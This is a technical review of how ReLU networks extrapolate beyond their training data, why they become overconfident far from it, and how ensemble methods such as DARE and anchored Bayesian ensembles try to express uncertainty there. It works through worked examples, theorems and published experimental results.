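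These fits pass through every training point, which corresponds to very weak weight decay. Stronger decay makes the weights smaller but leaves some training error. If training minimises the summed squared error on the three points plus λ times the cost, the slope at the far left is still between 0.85 and 0.9 at λ = 0.1. The function becomes constant only when λ reaches 2, and its value is then 2/3, which matches none of the three targets.

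Savarese and colleagues also trained two networks, one with 20 hidden neurons and one with 100, on ten points with a weak penalty. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but learned different functions, because a slope can change gradually or abruptly at the same total cost. Networks with two, three and four hidden layers also learned minimum-cost functions on these points. Savarese and colleagues call that result anecdotal, and their theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer.

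### Which minimum-norm fit, and what the biases change

In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, Hanin (2021) described all the minimum-norm fits of a slightly different network, which adds to the ReLU neurons a linear term ax + b that the norm doesn't count. A straight line then needs no norm, so the second number disappears and the norm needed to represent a function is its total change of slope. Every minimum-norm fit of this network continues the first and last segments of the connect-the-dots line indefinitely. For the two points above, the only such fit is the line through them.

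Minimum-norm fits can still differ between two neighbouring data points wherever the data bend in the same direction at both. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on the curve y = x², and the slopes between them are 1, 3 and 5. Between x = 1 and x = 2, a minimum-norm fit can be any convex function that stays below the connecting line and above the extensions of the two neighbouring segments. At x = 1.5 this allows every output from 1.5 to 2.5, and the true value is 2.25. At x = 10 every minimum-norm fit outputs 44, while the true value is 100. An ensemble of such fits would show uncertainty between x = 1 and x = 2 but none at x = 10, where its error is 56.

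Hanin's error bound is also much tighter within the range of the data than outside it. He proved that a minimum-norm fit is never steeper than the function that generated the data. If that function has a steepest slope of L, and m training points are evenly spaced on the interval from 0 to 1, the error on the interval is at most 2L/m. With L = 1 and 100 points, that is 0.02. At a distance D beyond the last point, the same argument gives a bound of 2LD, which grows in proportion to D.

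Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent with a vanishing weight penalty reaches one of these fits. He points out that earlier work obtained the same set of functions with stochastic gradient descent, using random noise in the labels and no weight penalty. Explicit weight decay may therefore not be the only cause of this kind of extrapolation.

The results so far leave biases out of the norm, but many training set-ups decay them along with the weights. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) derives the penalty when the norm includes biases, again with an unpenalised linear term. The neuron c·ReLU(ax + b) has its kink at x = −b/a. Its smallest penalty after rescaling is |c|√(a² + b²), which equals |ac|√(1 + x²) at the kink. Changing the slope by 1 therefore adds a penalty of 1 at x = 0, 1.41 at x = 1 and 10.05 at x = 10. In the example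 with three points, the total penalty is 1.41 for continuing straight, 2.41 for flattening at 0, and 12.6 for turning to slope 5 at x = 2.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that penalising the biases makes the minimum-norm fit unique. In the example with four points, joining the points with straight lines needs kinks at x = 1 and x = 2, each changing the slope by 2, for a total penalty of 7.30. A single kink of size 4 at x = 1.5 has a penalty of 7.21, so the minimum-norm fit has one kink. Its output at x = 1.5 is 1.5, which is further from the true value than the 2.5 given by joining the points. The extrapolation stays the same, because the unique fit also has no kinks beyond the outermost points and keeps the slopes of the first and last segments.

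More generally, Boursier and Flammarion show that the unique fit has the fewest possible kinks unless six or more consecutive points bend the same way. They illustrate this with networks of 200 hidden neurons. With a penalty on the biases, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that fit the data. Without the penalty, the kinks spread out and part of the function looked almost smooth. When the starting weights were small, both versions gave few kinks. They attribute this to gradient descent treating weights and biases alike.

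These test networks had no free linear term, and Boursier and Flammarion conclude that the term is harmless for their results about kinks. The term matters more for extrapolation. If the data are two points on a sloped line and biases are unpenalised, a network with the term continues the line on both sides, while a network without it has to flatten somewhere.

### Many inputs

Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the formula for the minimum norm needed to represent a function to functions of several inputs. Their formula replaces the total change of slope with a more complicated quantity, built from the function's higher derivatives and its averages over lines or planes. Having several inputs also allows some new kinds of extrapolation. Savarese and colleagues used ReLU neurons facing in all directions to construct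 a round bump that has a finite norm and fades to zero far away. Combinations of such bumps can fit any finite dataset, so a network with a finite norm can fit the data and still return to zero away from it. However, this construction needs infinitely many neurons and may not have the smallest norm of any fit.

A network with finitely many ReLU neurons divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. An input moving outward along a ray eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the output follows a straight line. This argument does not determine how far out the straight part begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave a rate for networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in the very wide limit that the NTK describes. The slope of the trained function along a direction v comes within ε of a final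 value β_v once the distance t from the origin is of order 1/ε.

The rate follows from how few neurons have kinks far along the ray. A neuron with incoming weights w and bias b has its kink at t = −b/(w·v). For the kink to lie beyond a large t, w must be nearly perpendicular to v, which is true of only a fraction of about 1/t of random neurons. The theorem describes the average prediction m(x) from the previous section, but the random starting function is also nearly linear along distant rays, because a bias-free ReLU network doubles its output when its input doubles. Changing the initialisation scale therefore changes the slopes of individual networks but not their linear form.

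Xu and colleagues tested the pattern on trained networks with different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the predictions along rays outside the training range, and the lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines or sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they could extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has many kinks but is linear along every ray from the origin.

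Even for a linear target, good extrapolation depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide network recovers the target everywhere as the number of examples grows, if the training distribution covers all directions from the origin. When they held one input variable constant during training, or restricted some variables to one sign, the errors outside the training data were much larger. This agrees with the linear model, whose data also left one direction undetermined.

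The final slope β_v varies with direction and can be zero. Where it is nonzero, the output grows in proportion to distance, so variability across inputs grows too. None of these experiments varied weight norm, so they show that the extrapolation is linear but not how norm affects its slope.

Ziomek and colleagues more recently found the same behaviour in tests with one input. They trained ReLU networks with two layers of 128 neurons on points from a sine wave, a line and a parabola, with five random starts for each. Without layer normalisation, which bounds the output, the networks typically continued the trend at the edge of the data. The researchers also proved that, for very wide networks of this kind, some training sets make the average output grow without limit.

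Continuing the trend predicts some functions better than others. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) compared a standard fully connected network with other methods on inputs outside the training range. On cos(10x) + 0.5x with slight noise, the network's mean squared error rose from 0.0002 inside the range to 2.37 outside. Predicting 0.5x alone would give an error of about 0.5. On measurements from two air-quality sensors, the same kind of network had an error of 0.32 inside the range and 0.23 outside. Outside the range, a Gaussian process, whose predictions return to a preset average away from the data, did better than the network on the wave (1.40) but worse on the sensor data (0.71).

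### Confidence far from the data

A classifier usually turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each class's output and divides it by the sum over all classes. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. If the outputs keep changing linearly along a ray, the gaps between them usually grow, so confidence rises. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for almost every input x, the confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

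The proof begins with the region that the ray never leaves. There, the output for class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k contains the slopes for that class and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest v_k·x eventually leads, and its lead over any other class j is

α(v_k − v_j)·x + a_k − a_j,

which grows in proportion to α. The leading class's probability is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes. Every term in that sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

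The theorem requires a network that is linear in each of finitely many regions, which includes ReLU networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections. It also requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. A network whose output had become completely constant would violate this condition, but Hein and colleagues consider any other violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes only directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope. Finally, α must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images.

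Weight norm affects how soon confidence saturates. To reach 99.9%, the leading class needs a lead of at least 6.9 over every other class, since e^6.9 is about 1,000. If a bias-free classifier with three weight layers and two classes has a lead that grows by 1 per unit of distance, it reaches 99.9% at a distance of 6.9. Halving every weight divides the lead by 8, which increases that distance to about 55. Confidence still tends to 1 unless the weights are scaled all the way to zero.

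Dividing the outputs by a temperature T, a common correction for overconfidence, has the same effect as dividing the last layer's weights and biases by T. Hein and colleagues note that it cannot remove the problem either. A small product of spectral norms, K, at least guarantees a delay before confidence saturates. One output's lead over another can change by at most √2·K per unit of distance, so from a point where two classes tie for the largest output, confidence cannot reach 99.9% within a distance of 4.9/K. A large K does not guarantee early saturation, because K only gives an upper bound on how fast the outputs change.

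Hein and colleagues measured the distance in image classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. They tested one set of classifiers with ordinary training and another that was also trained to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to produce high confidence.

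| Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Training with noise images | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |

Training with noise images delayed saturation on three of the datasets, by a very large amount for digits, but did not prevent it on any. The ordinary classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the enlarged noise images after their pixel values were forced back into the valid range. Overconfidence therefore does not depend on impossible pixel values, even though the theorem relies on them.

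Hein and colleagues trained all the classifiers with the same weight decay strength, 5 × 10⁻⁴, because they regarded it as well known that weight decay reduces overconfidence. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of weight norm, but it shows that overconfidence far from the data persists under ordinary weight decay. Their other theorem shows that radial basis function networks, whose neurons respond only near stored points, assign nearly equal probability to every class far from the data.

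Saturated confidence is little guide to how much predictions vary across networks. Suppose ten classifiers are all nearly certain at the same distant input. If they agree on the class, their average prediction is also nearly certain, but if they split evenly between two classes, it gives each class about 50%. The theorem allows both outcomes because it determines how confident each network becomes, while the class depends on the slopes the network learned in training.

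## Ensembles trained to have large weights

Whether classifiers agree far from the data depends on the slopes they learned, so a suitable training rule might keep those slopes different. Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles (DARE), a method from de Mathelin and colleagues, is meant to do this by making every network's weights as large as possible while still fitting the training data acceptably. The goal is for the networks to agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

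### The argument

De Mathelin and colleagues start from an ensemble of networks with large weights, whose outputs differ widely at every input. To predict the training data accurately, the networks must produce similar outputs on it, which requires some of the weights to shrink. If all the other weights stay as large as possible, the outputs should still differ wherever the training data did not force them to be similar.

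Which weights can stay large depends on how active the neurons are on the training data. Changing a strongly active neuron's outgoing weights alters the training outputs and raises the loss, but the same change has little effect if the neuron is weakly active. Large weights should therefore be found mostly among the outgoing weights of weakly active neurons. When an OOD input strongly activates one of these neurons, large values pass through the network, and their size and sign differ between ensemble members. The neuron c·ReLU(x − 10) from the earlier examples is the extreme case.

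De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* that weight decay and small starting weights confine ensembles to networks with low weights, although networks with high weights can fit the data equally well. On this view, standard training removes useful disagreement between ensemble members.

The argument relies on the DARE paper's explicit assumption that larger weights in each network mean more variance between networks. This cannot hold in general, because compensated rescaling can enlarge the weights without changing any output. The effect on variance depends on which weights the training rule enlarges and whether they grow differently in different networks.

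### The algorithm

Each network minimises

L(θ) − λR(θ), with R(θ) = (1/d) Σₖ log θₖ²,

where L is the training loss and d is the number of weights. The switch λ is 1 if the loss is at or below a threshold τ, and 0 if it is above. The algorithm resets λ after every batch of training examples. At first the loss is high and training proceeds as usual. Once the loss falls to τ, the reward for large weights comes on and the weights grow until the loss exceeds τ again. The reward then goes off until ordinary training has repaired the fit. In a test by de Mathelin and colleagues, leaving the reward on permanently made the loss explode, while leaving it off gave only a small increase in the weights.

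The derivative of the reward with respect to a weight c is 2/(dc), so the reward pushes weights away from zero, and pushes small weights hardest. How far a weight grows when it has no effect on the loss depends heavily on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate μ, c² for such a weight rises by about 4μ/d per step, which is very slow in a large network. With 20,000 weights and a learning rate of 0.001, 3,500 steps take c from 0.5 to 0.5007. The DARE experiments used Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Under Adam, the same weight can move by up to about 0.001 per step and reach about 4 in the same number of steps.

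The members train separately, and no term in the objective compares one network with another, so in theory they could all reach the same solution. De Mathelin and colleagues never saw this in their experiments, and attribute the differences between members to the random starting weights and the randomness of training. The sign of each weight is important to these differences. The reward falls to minus infinity at zero, so while it is on, each weight keeps its initial sign. If an unused weight grows to 5 in half the members and to −5 in the other half, the members disagree strongly, but if it grows to 5 in all of them, they agree on a large and arbitrary output.

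Compensated rescaling can also increase the logarithmic reward. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a changes the sum of log θ² by 2(n_in − n_out)·log a, where n_in and n_out are the numbers of incoming and outgoing weights. The change is zero between layers of equal width, but not at the edges of the network. In a network with 2 inputs and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, a neuron in the first hidden layer has 2 incoming and 100 outgoing weights. Dividing its incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 raises the sum by about 451 (leaving out biases) without changing the network's output. The threshold does not prevent this, because the loss stays the same. Some of the growth in weight norm under DARE may therefore have no effect on the network's function, and the published weight curves do not separate this part from the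 rest.

### How a variance budget is divided among the weights

For linear networks, de Mathelin and colleagues derive how much each weight should vary across the ensemble. The networks compute θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ, and some set of true weights θ* fits the training data exactly. Let sₖ² be the mean squared value of feature k in the training data. They assume that the members' weights scatter independently around θ*, with variance σₖ² for weight k. This scatter raises the expected training loss by the sum of sₖ²σₖ² over all features, so the same variance in a weight raises the loss more when its feature is larger in the training data.

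The threshold limits the total. If B is the loss that the ensemble can afford, the problem is to

maximise Σₖ log(θₖ*² + σₖ²) subject to Σₖ sₖ²σₖ² ≤ B.

The objective stands in for the average reward. The expected value of θₖ² is θₖ*² + σₖ², and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the problem maximises an upper bound on the reward rather than the reward itself. At the best solution, every weight that varies gives the same gain per unit of loss. This yields Theorem 1:

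σₖ² = max(A/sₖ² − θₖ*², 0),

where the constant A takes the value that uses up the budget exactly.

Engineers call this a water-filling solution. Multiplying the formula by sₖ² shows why. Each feature is like a vessel with its floor at height sₖ²θₖ*², and B is the total amount of water poured into the connected vessels. The water rises to a common level A, and its depth in each vessel is that feature's share of the budget. A feature that is large in the data and has a large true weight has a high floor, so its vessel may get no water.

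Take two features with mean squares 1 and 0.01, true weights 1 and 0, and a budget of 0.05.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean square in training data | 1 | 0.01 |
| True weight | 1 | 0 |
| Height of the floor | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the budget | 0 | 0.05 |
| Variance of the weight | 0 | 5 |

The water level is 0.05, far below the first weight's floor, so the second weight gets all the variance, 0.05/0.01 = 5. The first weight would start to vary only if the budget exceeded 1.

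Corollary 1 turns these values into disagreement at an input x:

Var[h(x)] = Σₖ xₖ²σₖ².

At (1, 0.1), an input of typical size for the training data, the variance is 0.1² × 5 = 0.05. At (1, 3), the variance is 3² × 5 = 45, which is a standard deviation of 6.7 around the correct output of 1. The ensemble's predictions vary widely when a feature that was always small in training becomes large.

The logarithm spreads the budget over several features. If a third feature has a mean square of 0.02 and a true weight of 0, the second and third weights get variances of 2.5 and 1.25. If the reward were the sum of the squared weights, the whole budget would go to the second weight, and the ensemble would miss an unusual value of the third feature. De Mathelin and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing the logarithm.

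### What the size of the disagreement means

The predicted variance depends on B, and so on how much training error the user tolerates. In the example, doubling the budget doubles the variance at (1, 3) to 90, even though the data are the same. The method can rank inputs by how unusual they are, but the threshold sets the scale of its uncertainty.

In classical regression with uncorrelated features and independent noise of variance 0.05, the least-squares estimate of the second weight has a variance of 0.05/(0.01n), or 5/n, where n is the number of training examples. Both this formula and DARE's divide by the mean square of the feature, but with 1,000 examples the classical variance is 0.005 and DARE's is still 5. DARE's variance is therefore far too large for a user who is sure that the relationship is linear. De Mathelin and colleagues argue in the weight-entropy paper that uncertainty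 outside the training region can stay large even with unlimited data, because flexible networks can fit all the training data and still differ outside that region. This argument applies better to deep networks than to the theorem's linear model.

Ensemble members can also disagree because of a feature that doesn't matter. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) describes a classifier with two features of ordinary size, only one of which determines the label. If the other feature takes the value 1,000, the model should probably flag the input if that feature is a medical measurement, but it is right to ignore the value if the feature is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data look the same in both cases. With a budget of 0.05, feature sizes of 1 and true weights of 1 and 0, Corollary 1 gives a variance of 50,000 for the input (1, 1000)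 regardless of what the second feature means.

The formula also fails to detect some unusual inputs. De Mathelin and colleagues call sₖ² the variance of a feature, but they define it as the mean square, which differs from the variance if the feature's average is not zero. A feature that is always close to 10 in training has a tiny variance but a mean square of about 100, so its weight can hardly vary. If the feature drops to 0 at an OOD input, it adds nothing to the disagreement. The theory therefore predicts no uncertainty for inputs that only turn off features that were active in training, although it predicts high uncertainty for inputs that activate features that were usually near zero.

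### What the theorems assume

Theorem 1 describes the best distribution of independently scattered weights, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm produces such a distribution. In the two-feature example with a threshold of 0.05, a network that maximises the reward without exceeding the threshold ends with a first weight of 1.046 and a second weight of either 2.19 or −2.19, depending on its starting sign. If the signs are evenly split, the variance at (1, 3) is 43, close to the theorem's 45. But in an ensemble of five, the second weight has the same sign in every member one time in 16, and the members then agree completely on a wrong answer. A real network has many such weights, so agreement in all of them is much less likely.

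The assumption of independent scatter is a bigger problem when features are correlated. In the earlier example, with a single training input (1, 1) and target 2, every weight pair of the form (1 + t, 1 − t) fits exactly. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent preserves the difference between them, and the outputs at (3, −3) have a standard deviation of 0.42 across networks. Among pairs with two positive weights, DARE's reward is greatest at t = 0, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. With a threshold of 0.01 on the squared error, every such network moves to (1.05, 1.05) and outputs 0 at (3, −3). The weight norm is larger than in the ordinary ensemble, but the networks no longer disagree. The reward would drive the weights apart only in networks whose starting weights differed by more than 2.

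De Mathelin and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in the weight-entropy paper. When features are correlated, each can be large while some combination of them barely varies. A method that adjusts the spread of each weight separately cannot exploit that combination. Their later method measures the spread along such combinations.

Theorem 2 extends the result to deep networks with a lower bound on disagreement:

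Var[h(x)] ≥ γ Σ (average activation of neuron at x)² × (variance of its outgoing weights),

where the sum runs over the input features and all hidden neurons. The average is over the members of the ensemble, and each variance follows the formula of Theorem 1 with the neuron's average training activations in place of the feature. A single hidden neuron that is quiet on the training data and loud at x is then enough to make the ensemble disagree. This adds a route that the linear theorem lacks, because an input may look ordinary feature by feature and still activate an unusual neuron in a deeper layer.

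The constant γ is positive, but the theorem doesn't specify its value, which may be very small. The proof requires each activation function to preserve at least a fraction α of its input's variance, and each hidden layer can multiply γ by α. For ReLU with a normally distributed input centred on zero, α is about 0.34, so three layers can reduce the bound to about 4% of its value. If a neuron's input is negative in every ensemble member, ReLU outputs zero in all of them and removes the variance. De Mathelin and colleagues claim only that ReLU meets the condition when its input is centred on zero, which training doesn't guarantee.

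Theorem 2 also assumes that each layer separately satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1, with weights scattered independently around a shared average. Separately trained networks rarely have a useful shared average. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) points out that reordering a network's hidden neurons leaves its outputs unchanged. Neuron 7 in one member may therefore play the same role as neuron 52 in another, so averaging their weights position by position generally doesn't give a network that fits the data. Theorem 2 is best read as a description of how the mechanism could work in deep networks, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

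### Looking inside one network

De Mathelin and colleagues looked for the mechanism in two moons, a small classification problem in which the two classes form interlocking crescents in the plane. They trained each network on 200 points with squared error. Each had three hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and a linear output. The ensemble had 20 members and a threshold of 0.001.

For one network, they sorted the components of each hidden layer by how much they varied over the training data and compared this with the average size of the weights in front of them. Large weights were clearly associated with low-variance components. When they followed one OOD point through the network, its components grew from layer to layer. In the third hidden layer, the large components were roughly the 20 that varied least over the training data, which also had large weights in front of them.

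This matches the proposed mechanism, but only for one network and one OOD point. The test also measured output magnitude more than disagreement between members. A single network's uncertainty was the squared distance of its output from the nearer of the labels 0 and 1, so a network that outputs 8 counts as very uncertain even if every other member also outputs 8. The ensemble's score added the variance between members to these distances. By this score, DARE's uncertainty rose in all directions away from the crescents, while the ordinary ensemble's stayed low in some empty regions.

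Leaving out weight decay doesn't achieve this. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* trained an ensemble on two moons without weight decay to encourage diverse solutions. The members still divided the plane along nearly the same diagonal line and were confident far from the data. That experiment computed uncertainty from averaged probabilities, so the two experiments differ in more than how they treat the weights. But the result agrees with the observation that weights grow little unless the training rule makes them grow.

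### Counting vehicles under changed conditions

The regression tests used CityCam, a collection of traffic camera images, and the task was to count the vehicles in an image. De Mathelin and colleagues extracted features with ResNet50, an image network already trained on a large photograph collection. They then trained ensembles of five fully connected networks on these features, using three hidden layers of 100 neurons in each network. They set the DARE threshold 25% above the validation loss of an ordinary ensemble and repeated every experiment five times.

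In the camera shift, the ensembles were trained on images from five cameras and tested on images from five others. In the bus shift, the OOD images showed a large bus blocking much of the view. In the weather shift, the ensembles were trained on images from before 2 pm on one day and tested on images from later that day, when rain left drops on a lens.

The main score was the negative log-likelihood (NLL), for which lower is better. It penalises both errors that are large compared with the predicted uncertainty and wide predicted spreads. For a normal distribution, an error of 3 gives an NLL of 5.4 if the predicted standard deviation is 1 and 2.5 if it is 3. For an error of 0.5, the same increase in standard deviation raises the NLL from 1.0 to 2.0. The calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

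| Shift | OOD NLL, ordinary | OOD NLL, DARE | Training-domain NLL, ordinary | Training-domain NLL, DARE | OOD calibration error, ordinary | OOD calibration error, DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 6.04 | 3.64 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Bus | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Weather | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

On new cameras, DARE lowered the OOD score by 2.4, while the score on familiar cameras worsened by 0.15. It also beat four other methods designed to diversify ensembles. The best of these, a repulsive ensemble, scored 5.05. The improvement for large buses was smaller but clear. In the weather test, DARE was better calibrated than the ordinary ensemble but had a slightly worse NLL, by less than the spread between runs. The OOD set in that test included roughly two hours of images taken before the rain began at about 4 pm.

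These scores show that DARE's predictions were less overconfident under two of the shifts, but they are weaker evidence that its members disagreed more. Each network predicted a count and a noise variance, and the ensemble's total uncertainty combines the predicted noise with the disagreement between counts. Larger weights can raise either one, and NLL doesn't distinguish between them. A useful control, missing from the comparison, would be an ordinary ensemble with all its predicted spreads widened until its score on familiar images was as poor as DARE's.

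De Mathelin and colleagues also chose the stopping point differently for DARE. For the other methods, they restored the weights from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest validation loss. For DARE, they kept saving the network as long as its validation loss stayed below the threshold, which gave the weights more time to grow. A test in which they raised the tolerated loss in steps provides more direct evidence for the method. The OOD score generally improved and the score on familiar images became slightly worse, as the theory predicts.

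### Why softmax and convolutions got in the way

The first attempt to use DARE to detect unfamiliar images failed. De Mathelin and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the softmax function. DARE relies on large outputs to indicate uncertainty, but softmax assigns high confidence to a class whose output is much larger than the others, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

Softmax can also hide disagreement between networks. Suppose one network's raw output, or logit, for a class is 20 higher than for any other class, and a second network's is 200 higher. Both networks assign the class a probability of almost 1. Their probabilities can never differ by more than 1, however far apart their logits grow.

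Work on another kind of ensemble supports measuring disagreement before softmax. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) sampled 500 networks from a learned distribution over weights and measured how much they disagreed about the logit of the predicted class. On a range of image comparisons, these scores detected unfamiliar images better than mutual information, a standard measure of disagreement between probabilities, and they did equally well on the rest. But they only matched the entropy of the average prediction, a simple measure of overall uncertainty that also counts ordinary ambiguity in an image.

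The other part of the explanation concerns convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. De Mathelin and colleagues argue that these layers have fewer weights than fully connected ones, and so fewer that take their input from a quiet neuron and can be enlarged. Weight sharing should also limit growth, because a convolutional weight affects the training loss if its input is active at any position in any training image, so few of these weights can grow without affecting the loss. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

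They responded by removing the softmax, training with squared error, and using fully connected networks. For CIFAR-10, they kept a single pretrained convolutional network and replaced its last layer with an ensemble of fully connected networks. They say DARE is currently effective only in fully connected networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The revised method was tested in four comparisons, each run five times with ensembles of five networks. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing had to flag MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to flag SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-100 images, which belong to other classes. The table gives the detection score that Kobayashi and colleagues used, as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

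| Ensemble | Clothing vs digits | Clothing vs photographs | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with softmax | 62.7 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 86.4 |
| Squared error, no reward | 93.0 | 96.5 | 85.9 | 77.7 |
| DARE | 97.4 | 97.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 |

Large weights account for little of the most striking result in the table, the rise from 62.7 to 97.4 for digits. An ensemble trained with squared error and scored in the same way as DARE, but without the reward for large weights, reached 93.0. Changing the loss and score therefore added 30.3 points, and the reward added 4.4. Those 4.4 points are uncertain because the result of 93.0 had a standard deviation of 5.3 across runs.

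Measured against this control, the reward improved detection in all four comparisons, by 4.4, 1.2, 6.7 and 5.0 points. The effect is clearest on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviations were at most 1.2 points. However, switching to squared error had lowered detection by 5.0 points for house numbers and 8.7 for CIFAR-100. DARE more than made up for this on house numbers, but on CIFAR-100 a standard ensemble with softmax remained better by 3.7 points. All the members in the CIFAR-10 tests shared one convolutional network, so if it gave an unfamiliar image features close to those of a familiar class, the last layers received nearly the same input as they would for that class. That may explain the weaker result on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the training set most, but the experiments don't test it.

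Classification accuracy on clothing fell to 87.2% with DARE, from 89.2% for the standard ensemble and 88.6% with squared error alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 91.8%.

The standard ensemble's score of 62.7 is also unusually low. De Mathelin and colleagues say they followed the set-up of *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, in which an ordinary ensemble reached 95.8 on the same pair of datasets. When scored by the disagreement between its members' probabilities instead of the entropy of their average, it reached 97.5, about the same as DARE. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* lists two further results for ordinary ensembles of five, 86.1 and 83.9, and attributes the gap to architecture. Differences in design may therefore explain much of the variation. But a 35-point improvement over one weak baseline is little evidence of how DARE would compare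 with a well-performing ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the ordinary ensemble scored lower in the repulsive-ensemble paper (84.3) than in DARE's table (90.9).

The uncertainty score again mixes two of the output quantities. It adds the members' average squared distance from the ideal output for the class each one predicts to the variance between members. If all members predict the same class, the sum equals

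(distance of the average output from the ideal output)² + 2 × (variance between members).

An image can therefore get a high score because all the members produce the same extreme output. For example, if the ideal output for a class is 10 and all five networks output 40, the score is 900 (assuming the other outputs are ideal) and the variance is zero. The results support the claim that rewarding large weights makes unfamiliar images easier to detect with this score, at least in fully connected layers, but they don't show how much of the gain came from disagreement. Searches turned up no independent replication of DARE that separates the effect of disagreement from that of extreme outputs, and no published criticism of the method.

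## Learning or choosing a distribution over weights

DARE enlarges the weights of every network in an ensemble and relies on random starting signs to make the networks differ. Weights can be large without varying much between networks. If a weight has mean μ and standard deviation σ across the ensemble, its average square is μ² + σ², but only σ can make the networks disagree. Several methods control σ directly by choosing or learning a probability distribution over weights and drawing networks from it.

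### The prior variance

A Bayesian neural network begins with a prior, a distribution over weights that the user chooses before training. The prior is usually a normal distribution with mean zero. The training data turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. Each draw from the posterior is a complete network, so the spread of outputs at one input shows how much the output varies across networks.

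For a linear output layer on fixed features, the posterior has an exact formula. Let the rows of X be the training features, s² the prior variance of each weight and v the variance of the noise in the targets. The posterior covariance of the weights is

(XᵀX/v + I/s²)⁻¹.

The data term XᵀX/v is zero in any direction perpendicular to all the training features, so the posterior variance there equals the prior variance s². For example, in the linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with x₂ = 0 throughout training, the posterior variance of w₂ is s². The table assumes 100 training examples, a mean square of 1 for x₁ and a noise variance of 0.1.

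| Prior variance | Posterior variance of w₁ | Posterior variance of w₂ | Standard deviation of the output at (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 100 | 30 |

The posterior mean of w₂ is zero in every row, so the prior variance changes the disagreement at (0, 3) but not the average network's response to x₂. The data contain no information about which row is right.

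The choice of prior also matters in networks with hidden layers. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) fitted the same network to a one-input regression problem under two priors, one of which divided the weight variance by the network's width. They sampled the networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but accurate. The networks fit the data well under both priors, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different.

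### Anchored ensembles and fixed random networks

Accurate sampling is too slow for large networks. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed an ensemble that approximates it. Each member gets its own anchor, a full set of weights drawn once from the prior, and training minimises

(1/N) [Σ (target − output)² + (v/s²) Σ (weight − anchor)²],

where N is the number of training examples. With every anchor at zero, this is ordinary weight decay.

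In the linear model, the penalty alone determines w₂. Weight decay removes the disagreement at (0, 3), but anchoring pulls each member's w₂ to its own random value, which preserves the full spread of the prior. The strength of the penalty doesn't affect either result, provided that training converges. Anchoring also preserves disagreement in the earlier example with a single training input (1, 1), where DARE's reward removed it. The difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its anchored value, so with a prior variance of 1 the outputs at (3, −3) have a standard deviation of 4.2.

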